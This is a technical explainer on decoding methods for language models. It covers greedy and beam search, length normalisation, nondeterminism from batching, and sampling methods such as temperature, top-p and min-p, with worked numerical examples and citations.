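# Decoding language models by optimisation or by sampling: greedy search, beam search, accuracy and engagement

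## What a decoding method does, and the two families

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A decoding method is the rule that turns those probabilities into a finished sentence, program or story. Decoding methods fall into two families. Optimisation-based methods, of which greedy search and beam search are the best known, search for text that the model gives a high probability. Sampling-based methods choose each piece at random according to the model's probabilities, so likely pieces appear often and unlikely ones occasionally. Textbooks and product manuals usually recommend optimisation when the answer has to be right, and sampling when the text has to hold a reader's interest.

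### From scores to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts its usual size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit. Logits can be any numbers at all, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

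p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

Take a toy model with only three tokens to choose from after the prompt "The weather today is". It gives "cloudy" a logit of 2, "sunny" a logit of 1 and "wet" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same result, since only the differences between scores matter.)

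The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The x stands for the prompt and the y's for the tokens that follow it. Suppose the toy model gains a few more tokens for the later steps, and gives "and" a probability of 0.30 after "cloudy", and "cold" a probability of 0.20 after "cloudy and". The sequence probability of "cloudy and cold" is then the product 0.67 × 0.30 × 0.20, or about 0.04. This product shrinks quickly as a text grows, so software usually adds up logarithms instead, which leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. The text ends when the decoding method picks a special end-of-text token, which has a probability like any other token.

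### Why the model needs a rule

The toy model outputs a distribution over the next token, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Picking one token from that distribution is a separate problem, and somebody has to choose its standard of success. Even the natural choice of printing "cloudy", which has the highest probability, is a further decision. For this reason Aboulalaâ advises against the common description of a language model as predicting "the next best word".

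Most contexts have several good continuations, so a language model outputs a probability distribution, which can represent all of them and how common each one is. A model that output only one continuation would be wrong every time a writer in the training data had chosen a different one.

A decoding method cannot list all the possible texts and compare them, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens. Practical methods therefore build the text one step at a time. At each step they run the model to get a distribution over the next token, choose a token (or keep a few candidates), and add it to the text.

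Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, treated a text-generation service as a model followed by a decoding method. They showed that the decoding method leaves a recognisable mark on the output. Using the generated text and the model's own probabilities, they could identify the method and estimate its settings, at a cost of between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In their sample outputs for the prompt "Yesterday, I have decided to", greedy search produced a plan to write a blog post about recent events in the United States, while plain random sampling produced a trip to Africa "for the spiritual transformation".

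### Searching and drawing

Welleck (2026), in *Decoding Algorithms*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the subject into optimisation and sampling. Optimisation has a definite target:

ŷ = argmax_y p(y | x)

The target is the text y with the highest sequence probability, given the prompt, of all possible texts. Greedy search and beam search both look for this text, but neither is guaranteed to find it. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, while beam search extends several partial texts in parallel.

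Sampling draws a text at random in proportion to its probability, or to an altered probability, rather than searching for a single target. The most common alteration is temperature, a number that sharpens the distribution when below 1 and flattens it when above 1. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy search.

Aboulalaâ illustrates the difference by comparing sampling to throwing a dart at random at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece's length proportional to its token's probability. On a line one metre long, the toy model's "cloudy" takes up 67 centimetres, "sunny" 24 and "wet" 9. In a hundred throws, "wet" should come up about nine times. Greedy search always takes the longest piece, so a hundred runs give "cloudy" a hundred times.

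The names for the two families vary. Naseh and colleagues call them "maximization-based" and "sampling-based" methods. Welleck also calls the optimising family "mode-seeking" (the mode is the single most probable outcome of a distribution) and gives the statistician's name for the same goal, "maximum a posteriori" or MAP decoding. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) also uses "mode-seeking". *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), sorts the classical methods into "deterministic" and "stochastic".

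The division between deterministic and stochastic methods is nearly the same as the one between optimisation and sampling. A deterministic method always gives the same output for the same input. Greedy search and ordinary beam search do this, and samplers in general don't. But there are exceptions. An earlier run of Welleck's course (CMU, 2025) taught stochastic beam search, a search method that keeps several partial texts in play, as beam search does, but draws the next tokens at random. Wang and colleagues list contrastive search as deterministic, yet it penalises repetition, so it passes over the most probable text by design.

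A deterministic decoding rule may still produce varying results in practice. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns developers that even at a temperature of 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic". The distinction between optimising and sampling is not always clear either, since *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both greedy search and temperature sampling from one objective. For accuracy, how strongly a method favours probable text matters more than whether it uses random numbers.

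### Kinds of task and kinds of model

A closed-ended task, such as doing a sum or translating a sentence, has one or a few acceptable outputs, while an open-ended task, such as writing a story or holding a conversation, has very many. In closed-ended tasks the input largely determines the output, so *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) calls tasks such as translation and summarisation "strongly conditioned".

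The boundary between closed-ended and open-ended tasks is not sharp. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) classes question answering as closed-ended, while Naseh and colleagues group it with story generation, as a task where varied output is welcome. Each classification fits some questions. "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" has one answer, while "How should a beginner learn to cook?" has many. A result about question answering is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

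The effect of a decoding method also depends on the model. A base model is trained only to predict text. Familiar chat products use aligned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This further training changes the probabilities that the decoding method works with. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) compared base and aligned models of the Llama 2 generation and found that the choice of method mattered less for the aligned ones, which also repeated themselves far less under greedy search. Findings from base models, including much of the older case against greedy search, may therefore not carry over to a chatbot.

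A reasoning model is trained to write a long, step-by-step chain of thought before it answers. The decoding method chooses every token of both the chain of thought and the answer. Thousands of tokens can come between the question and the final few that a grader marks, and it is hard to predict how choosing the most likely token at each step will affect those final tokens.

### The usual advice

Most guidance for developers expresses the choice between the families as a temperature setting. Anthropic suggests a value near 0.0 for analytical and multiple-choice work and near 1.0 for creative writing. *Temperature*, a help page from the model developer Cohere, recommends lower values for tasks with a "correct" answer. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends greedy search for code and factual questions, beam search for translation and summaries, and top-p sampling,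 which draws only from the most probable tokens, for open-ended tasks. The exact temperatures are less settled. Roitman gives 0.7 as the common temperature for factual tasks in the pages on decoding, but about 0 in the pages on prompting.

Some authors go further than recommending greedy decoding. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a master's thesis on reducing false output, Candussio (2026) warns that sampling can produce incorrect or nonsensical text, "a problem which is not present in greedy decoding". This can't be literally true, because if a model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, greedy search will return that answer every time, while sampling would at least sometimes return another. The remark comes in a background chapter and is probably shorthand, but it is typical of how authors repeat the advice, as something too well known to need evidence.

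Dhar, Ramakrishnan and Munson (2025), in *Breakdance Video classification in the age of Generative AI*, reject the usual view that greedy decoding is more factual for their own task. They trained a model that handles both video and text to put one of four labels on ten-second clips of breakdancing, then compared greedy search with sampling at a temperature of 1.0. They conclude that a preference for probable tokens "does not necessarily translate to more factual accuracy", which is a sensible caution. They also conclude that sampling is the better choice for accuracy, but this goes beyond their results, which are closer to a draw and come from a narrow task. Greedy search had the higher overall test accuracy in six of ten paired comparisons, although sampling had the two widest leads, of eight or nine percentage points.

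Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* also departs from the usual advice to lower the temperature for tasks with right answers. It strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 for Gemini 3, a reasoning model, and warns that lower values may lead to looping or to worse performance on hard mathematics and reasoning. In July 2026 the developer Vincent Schmalbach reported that two newer Gemini models ignore the temperature setting altogether. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search has disappeared from conversational systems. For many users of commercial chatbots, the company has therefore already chosen between the families, though people who run open models on their own machines still choose for themselves.

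### Three claims inside the advice

The advice to optimise for accuracy and sample for interest contains three separate claims:

1. Optimisation finds more probable text than sampling does.
2. More probable text is more accurate.
3. Sampling makes text more engaging, at a cost in accuracy.

Whether optimisation finds more probable text than sampling is a question about search. It is the easiest of the three questions to check, because we can run both kinds of method and compare the sequence probabilities. Optimisation may not always find more probable text, since greedy search looks only one token ahead.

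The step from probable to accurate is the weakest part of the argument. Basic training fits a model to its corpus, and the training objective includes no measure of factual accuracy. As Aboulalaâ stresses, a high probability therefore means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. Typical text is often correct. Most people who write down the capital of France write "Paris", so a model that has learned what people write will put "Paris" first. But the most probable text can be wrong where a mistake is popular, or where the corpus has so little on a subject that the most likely continuation only sounds plausible. Alignment training can make correct answers more probable, but only as far as its rewards track correctness. How often typical text is also correct has to be measured for each task.

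The claim that sampling makes text more engaging but less accurate has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. Readers might well prefer sampled stories to those produced by greedy search, but that would not show that the sampled stories contain more errors. A story about an invented village has few facts to get wrong, and a sampled solution to an equation can take an unusual route and still reach the right number.

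## Greedy search and beam search, step by step

Greedy search and beam search only approximate a search for the most probable text, because checking every possible text is infeasible. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. Even for texts of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a computer that scored a billion texts a second would need about ten million years.

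Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so an exact search can drop any beginning that is already less probable than a complete text it has found. Researchers have used this method to run exact searches on translation models, but with a large model and a long answer, far too many beginnings remain to check.

A small tree can show how greedy search and beam search work. Suppose a model generates texts of exactly two tokens. The first token is A, B or C, and the options for the second depend on the first.

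| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.5) | A1 (0.4) | 0.20 |
| A (0.5) | A2 (0.3) | 0.15 |
| A (0.5) | A3 (0.3) | 0.15 |
| B (0.4) | B1 (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | B2 (0.1) | 0.04 |
| C (0.1) | C1 (1.0) | 0.10 |

### Greedy search

1. Start with the prompt.
2. Run the model to get a probability for every possible next token.
3. Add the most probable token to the text.
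4. Stop if that was the end-of-text token, or if the text has reached a maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

On the tree, greedy search takes A (0.5) and then A1 (0.4), producing a text with probability 0.20. The most probable text is B-B1, at 0.36. Greedy search misses it because A is more probable than B at the first step, and the three probabilities available then don't indicate that A's share will later split three ways.

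Random sampling returns B-B1 36% of the time, and the average probability of a sampled text is about 0.23, slightly above that of the greedy result. So greedy search, although it is an optimisation method, can produce less probable text than sampling does on average. This takes a contrived tree, and on real text greedy output is normally much more probable than a random sample.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, so a text with a less probable start can still be chosen if its continuation is probable enough. The number of texts it keeps is the beam width, k.

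1. Start with the prompt as the only partial text.
2. Extend every partial text by every token in the vocabulary, and work out the probability of each result.
3. Keep the k most probable results and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, then return the best finished text.

With a width of 2, the first step keeps A (0.5) and B (0.4) and discards C. The second step compares all five continuations of A and B. The top two are B-B1 (0.36) and A-A1 (0.20), and the search returns B-B1. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy search, as *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) points out.

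A wider beam makes this kind of mistake less often, but can still make it. Suppose the first-token probabilities are instead 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and A and B each split evenly between two continuations. A beam of width 2 again discards C and returns a text with a probability of 0.18. The most probable text is C-C1, with a probability of 0.30.

It is usually hard to know how often this happens, because nobody knows the true best text. *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (Yao and Zhu, 2026) avoids this problem by studying product recommendation, where each product has a four-token code and the model generates the codes of products a shopper may want next. The catalogues held only about 12,000 to 18,000 products, so Yao and Zhu could score every one and compare the true top ten with what beam search found. A beam width of 50 recovered between 88% and 99% of the true top ten, depending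 on the dataset and the coding scheme. Every missing product had dropped out at the first token.

They then used a width of 100 for the first token and much smaller widths later, without extending more partial texts in total. This recovered at least 98% in every case. The search now followed the model's own ranking more closely, but this improved prediction only slightly because the ranking was not very good. In the case with the largest gain, recovery rose from 88% to 99%, while the number of shoppers whose actual next product appeared in the list rose only from 659 to 677, out of 35,598.

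### Diverse beam search

The partial texts in a beam often differ by only a word or a comma. Diverse beam search divides the beam into groups and lowers a token's score in one group if an earlier group has chosen it at the same step.

Suppose the search runs on the original tree with two groups of one partial text each. The first group picks A. Without a penalty the second would also pick A, but a large enough penalty makes it pick B instead. The first group then finishes with A-A1 and the second with B-B1. The penalty makes the search explore more varied texts, but the search sometimes passes over a more probable one.

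### Why the search favours short texts

Each further token multiplies the sequence probability by a number no greater than 1, so raw probability tends to favour a two-word answer over a full one. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) corrects scores for length for this reason. The bias grows with the beam width because, according to the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a wider search is better at finding the short texts.

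Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, traced the problem to the end-of-text token. If a translation model gives stopping immediately a probability of 1 in 24,000, the empty translation has that probability, and a full translation scores higher only if the product of its token probabilities is greater. In their example, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the probability of the correct translation had fallen below that of the empty one by the third step.

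A narrow beam avoids this trap by accident. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam of ordinary width dropped it immediately, but a beam wide enough to keep it could return it as the final output. In their Russian–English system, translations averaged 90% of the correct length at a width of 10 but only 31% at a width of 1,000, where more than a third were empty.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

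score(y) = log p(y | x) / |y|

Suppose a two-token text has a log-probability of −2.0 and a five-token text has −3.0. The short text is more probable, but dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens gives scores of −1.0 and −0.6, which rank the long text first.

Google's system used a gentler version, with an adjustable strength α:

score(y) = log p(y | x) / lp(y), where lp(y) = (5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

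When α is 0, the formula ranks texts by probability alone. The added 5 weakens the length correction so much that the short text in the example above still scores higher at α = 1, with −1.71 against −1.80. Google chose α = 0.2 and added a separate penalty for leaving parts of the source sentence untranslated.

A third method adds a fixed reward γ for every token, so the score becomes log p(y | x) + γ|y|. Murray and Chiang found that both this reward and plain division by length brought the translations back to roughly the right length, even at a beam width of 1,000.

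All these formulas change what the search maximises. Murray and Chiang regard them as repairs to the model, although designers usually present them as details of the search. A beam search with length normalisation no longer looks for the most probable text, so its successes in translation are weaker evidence than they first appear that probable text is accurate.

### When to stop

When beam search ranks texts by plain probability, it can stop once its best finished text is more probable than every unfinished text in the beam. Extending a text never raises its probability, so continuing the search from this beam could not produce a better result.

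Length corrections break the guarantee, because a longer text may gain enough reward to overtake a shorter one. *When to Finish?* (2018) restores it by giving the reward only up to an estimated length. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes the estimate for translation as the length of the source sentence times the average number of target words per source word.

Common software follows simpler rules. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, found that two different algorithms are both called beam search. In the version that many papers assume, finished texts stay in the beam and compete with unfinished ones, and the search stops when all k are finished. The version in popular libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers sets finished texts aside, keeps extending k unfinished ones, and stops once it has collected k finished texts.

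The choice between the two versions affected the results. On one set of news summaries, the version common in papers scored 33.1 for overlap with human summaries, the library version 34.4, and greedy search 34.3. In translation, the two versions scored similarly. A report that beam search did better or worse than greedy search is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the version.

Kasai and colleagues also proposed multiplying k by a "patience factor" to set how many finished texts the library version collects before it stops. A factor of 2 improved translations, and a factor of 0.5 improved summaries.

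### Time and memory

At each step, greedy search extends one partial text and beam search extends k, the beam width. With k = 5 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beam search scores 250,000 candidates per step, or 25 million for a text of 100 tokens. This is a tiny fraction of the number exact search would have to score.

Graphics processors can extend several partial texts in parallel, so beam search does not take k times as long as greedy search. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* tested beam widths of 4 and 8 and found that ordinary and diverse beam search took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy search, with the gap widening as texts grew longer. That test ran one request at a time. On a busy server, other users' requests already fill the parallel capacity, so the extra partial texts have to compete for it.

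Memory is harder to manage. To avoid repeating work, a model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token it has processed. The partial texts in a beam can share the stored results for the prompt but need their own for everything after it. At each step, some partial texts branch and others are dropped, which can force the software to copy blocks of memory. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *xGR* that memory use under a standard scheme rose sharply with beam width, largely because of this copying.

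### Why greedy output varies on real servers

On real servers, greedy search often gives different texts for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers round the result of each calculation to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

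A model's logits are computed with very long sums, so changing the order of addition can change their last digits. This can change which token ranks first only when the top two are almost tied. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can end up very different.

Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, pointed to parallel processing, in which the scheduling of simultaneous threads determines the order of the sums. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), argued that this does not explain the changes that occur when running language models. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, the results were identical.

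Thinking Machines blamed batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on traffic, so a user's supposedly deterministic answer can depend on how busy the server is.

To test this, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model a thousand times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand answers were the same. That software was slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

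Near-ties are uncommon, but a longer text is more likely to contain one. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 token choices, first without batching and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the top token 62 times (0.19%), always where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. If such flips were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. Flips also depend heavily on the number format. In another run, the researchers counted 320 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and none with 32-bit numbers.

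Other parts of the software can also change the output, as batching can. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the code that computes attention and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

For a reasoning model, the differences can change the final score. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy search on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With bfloat16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve, or roughly three of the competition's 30 problems. Two models without reasoning training varied by less than 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on this test almost disappeared.

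A single greedy score is therefore less reliable than it looks, and a small difference in score between greedy search and sampling may come from the hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone reporting one greedy run. When there is enough compute, they prefer doing many sampled runs and reporting the average with error bars.

### Where beam search came from, and where it is now

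Beam search began in speech recognition with the Harpy system, which Bruce Lowerre described in a 1976 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers later used it for machine translation, first with statistical models and then with neural networks. Google's 2016 translation system typically kept 8 to 12 partial translations, and its quality fell only slightly when it kept 4 or 2. In 2022 Kasai and colleagues still called beam search a dominant method for translation, summarisation and image captioning.

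Some of the heaviest use of beam search in 2026 is in recommending products and advertisements. Kuaishou's advertising platform serves more than 400 million people, and its production system runs beam search with a width of 512, according to *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026). *GRACE* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can generate thousands of advertisements per request. The system in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) changes the beam width from step to step and with the amount of traffic.

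Beam search suits this work unusually well. The output is a code of three or four tokens, so there is no length bias to correct, and the models are small (Kuaishou's has 0.16 billion parameters). The service also needs a ranked list, which beam search produces. Sun and colleagues add that random sampling can easily miss highly probable products or generate codes that match no product. But invalid codes are not unique to sampling, since close to half of the items their own system generated without a filter were invalid.

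Chat systems favoured sampling instead. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* observed in 2024 that developers using OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 could set only the temperature and top-p. The engineering reasons are clearest in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its developers planned to remove beam search from the core of a rewritten version and imitate it from outside. *V1 Engine*, a history of that rewrite, explains that treating each request as a single text made scheduling much simpler. Demand also seems to have been low. In *Deprecation of the best_of Sampling Parameter in vLLM V1*, WoosukKwon cited little use and industry trends as reasons for dropping a related option, which generated several answers and returned the most probable one.

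Beam search is also a poor fit for conversation. A chatbot shows its answer as it writes, but beam search may abandon its leading text halfway through, after the user has read part of it. Chat answers can run to thousands of tokens, which adds to the memory beam search needs. In open-ended text, searching for high probability also tends to produce repetition.

People who run their own models can still use beam search. vLLM's documentation page *beam search* describes it as a separate module. In October 2025, stnie (2025), a contributor to NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, added beam search to one of the software's components and noted that the feature's performance still needed work.

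## Sampling methods, and how far they too are optimisation

At each step, a sampling method reshapes the model's distribution over the next token and then draws one token at random from the result. Aboulalaâ separates these two stages because the methods differ only in the first. The reshaping usually moves probability towards the token greedy search would pick, so most sampling in practice is partly optimisation. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* derives greedy search and the common samplers from a single optimisation problem.

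### Plain sampling

Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, skips the reshaping and draws from the model's own distribution:

y_t ~ p(· | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

At the first step of the A/B/C tree, it picks A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%.

Sampling one token at a time produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Working token by token is therefore exact for sampling but only approximate for optimisation, as when greedy search missed B-B1.

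The weakness of plain sampling is that it can pick tokens from the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of avoiding all of them for 500 tokens is 0.97^500, or about one in four million. A single bad token can also spoil the text after it, because it becomes part of the model's context.

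Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace the tail to training. The training loss for each token is −log p, which is infinite if the model gave that token a probability of zero. A model therefore does best to put a little probability on everything. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

p(v) = w × p_true(v) + (1 − w) × p_smooth(v)

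Here p_true is the real distribution of the language, p_smooth is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and w is close to 1. On this view, the purpose of a good sampler is to undo the smoothing by removing the tokens that only p_smooth supports.

To illustrate, Hewitt and colleagues took a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four by counting, and mixed in a uniform distribution. Its text became nonsense as soon as it sampled a word that had never followed those four in the training data. A neural model should recover better, because it can generalise to word sequences it has never seen. The mixture is also an idealisation, as they acknowledge.

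### Temperature

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, squaring the tree's probabilities gives 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, and dividing by their total of 0.42 gives about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At T = 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19.

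Temperature removes no tokens. A temperature below 1 shrinks the tail's share of the probability, and one above 1 increases it. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to name what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to make a rainbow. At T = 1, "light" had a probability of 98.3%, and the tokens outside the six most probable shared about 0.1%. At T = 3, "light" fell to 34.4%, and the share of those tail tokens rose to roughly 46%.

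A temperature that is too low can cause endless repetition. According to Aboulalaâ, the Chinese developer DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its open models, to avoid both this and the incoherence caused by a temperature that is too high.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p sampling both delete the tail outright. They keep a set S of tokens and rescale the probabilities inside it:

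p'(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in S, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the tokens in S. In top-k sampling, S holds the k most probable tokens. In top-p sampling, S is the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

On the tree, top-k with k = 2 keeps A and B. Their probabilities add up to 0.9, so their new probabilities are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. Top-p at 0.8 gives the same result, because A has only 0.5 and adding B brings the total to 0.9.

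Top-k's main defect is that k is fixed. A k of 50 keeps one good token and 49 poor ones after "The capital of France is", but discards nearly all of the thousands of sensible continuations after the single word "The". Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, add that the rescaling makes any surviving poor tokens more probable. They proposed top-p sampling so that the number of tokens kept could vary with the shape of the distribution.

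But top-p can also remove good tokens. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document began with "Donald". Top-p at 0.95 therefore removes every other continuation. After "My name", it keeps "is" and removes "was". In general, top-p can remove a token with a probability of almost 1 − p. At p = 0.95 that is almost 5%, which is high for a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

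Hewitt and colleagues' first remedy, ε-sampling, keeps every token above a fixed small probability, such as 0.0003. This saves the other Donalds, but after "The" it would discard many sensible words whose individual probabilities are very low. Their second method, η-sampling, therefore lowers the threshold when the distribution is flat:

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is.

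When a developer combines temperature with top-p, temperature usually comes first. The order can change which tokens are kept. At T = 3 the tree's probabilities become 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. A and B add up to 0.77, so top-p at 0.8 has to keep C. If top-p came first, it would remove C before temperature was applied. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advise developers to adjust temperature or top-p but not both. He sees no theoretical basis for this advice, though he grants that the combination is hard to tune blind.

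### Min-p

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p sampling for high temperatures. Its threshold is a fraction of the top token's probability:

S = {v : p(v) ≥ p_base × p_max}

1. Find the probability of the most probable token, p_max.
2. Multiply it by a chosen fraction, p_base. Nguyen and colleagues suggest 0.05 to 0.1.
3. Delete every token below the result.
4. Rescale the rest and draw.

On the tree, a p_base of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.05 and keeps all three tokens. A p_base of 0.3 raises it to 0.15 and removes C.

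| Method | Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sampling | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Temperature | T = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Temperature | T = 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Top-k | k = 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Top-p | p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Min-p | p_base = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Min-p | p_base = 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

In the rainbow example at T = 3, top-p gave "light" a probability of 38.2% and still allowed "water" and "moisture". Min-p kept only "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%. The published figures fit a p_base of 0.1, which puts the threshold at 3.44%, just above the 3.4% for "water". At 0.05, the other end of the suggested range, min-p would also have kept "water", "sunshine", "a" and "moisture".

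So min-p reduces the damage from high temperatures but doesn't prevent it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, a small Mistral model using min-p solved 31% of the problems at T = 1, 18% at T = 1.5, 6% at T = 2 and none at T = 3. With top-p, the score was already below 1% at T = 1.5. Min-p too excludes the other Donalds. With "Trump" at 0.96 and a p_base of 0.05, the threshold is 0.048, and all the other tokens together hold only 0.04, so none of them can reach it.

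*Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes placing the cut-off at a sharp drop in the sorted logits, to make it independent of temperature. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the method kept only "Paris" at both T = 1 and T = 5, while the rival methods also kept varying numbers of stray tokens.

### How different the cut-off rules are

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that almost all these rules sort the tokens by probability and keep the top of the list, differing only in where they cut. So given any two such rules, one keeps every token the other keeps, and perhaps more. Greedy search belongs to the same family, since it is top-k with k = 1.

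This makes the difference between two rules easy to calculate for a single step. If the narrower rule keeps a total probability of Z_A and the wider one keeps Z_B, the two can use the same random draws so that their choices differ with a probability of only 1 − Z_A/Z_B. On the tree, top-p at 0.8 keeps 0.9 and plain sampling keeps 1, so their choices need to differ only 10% of the time. The choices of greedy search and top-p at 0.8 differ 44% of the time.

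Small differences between samplers add up over a long text. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 on school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, using the same random draws for both wherever possible. Within 256 tokens, 73% of the paired outputs had diverged, and within 1,024 tokens about 94% had. Accuracy barely changed, differing by at most 2.4 percentage points between two samplers in the eight comparisons where they measured it. They also cite a re-examination by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which min-p's reported advantage disappeared once every sampler was tuned equally.

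Locally typical sampling is an exception to the nesting, and one of the few samplers in use that can rule out the greedy choice. It ranks tokens by how close −log p(v) is to the entropy of the distribution, so it favours tokens about as surprising as the average draw. On the tree the entropy is 0.94, and −log p is 0.69 for A, 0.92 for B and 2.30 for C. B is closest, so a strict setting would keep B alone. In Khanbayov and Kurban's logs, a strict version of the method excluded the most probable token at 8.8% of steps.

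### One optimisation problem for a single token

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* divides each decoding step differently. The decoder first chooses a distribution q over the next token, and only then picks a token from q. The best q is the solution to this problem:

maximise Σ_v q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q), with q in C

Here s(v) is the model's score for token v, either its logit or its log-probability, and the sum is the expected score under q. Ω is a penalty on the shape of q, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. C is the set of permitted distributions.

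Greedy search is the case λ = 0, where only the expected score matters. The expected score is a weighted average of the token scores, so it is highest when q puts all its probability on the top-scoring token. With log-probabilities as scores, the tree's tokens score −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30, and the solution is q = (1, 0, 0).

For softmax sampling, the penalty is negative entropy:

Ω(q) = Σ_v q(v) log q(v)

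This penalty is smallest when q is spread evenly, so it pulls against the expected score. At the best q, shifting a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total. The marginal gain must therefore be the same for every token. Calling this common value η gives:

s(v) − λ(1 + log q(v)) = η

Solving for q(v) gives a constant times exp(s(v)/λ), and since the probabilities must add up to 1:

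q(v) = exp(s(v)/λ) / Σ_u exp(s(u)/λ)

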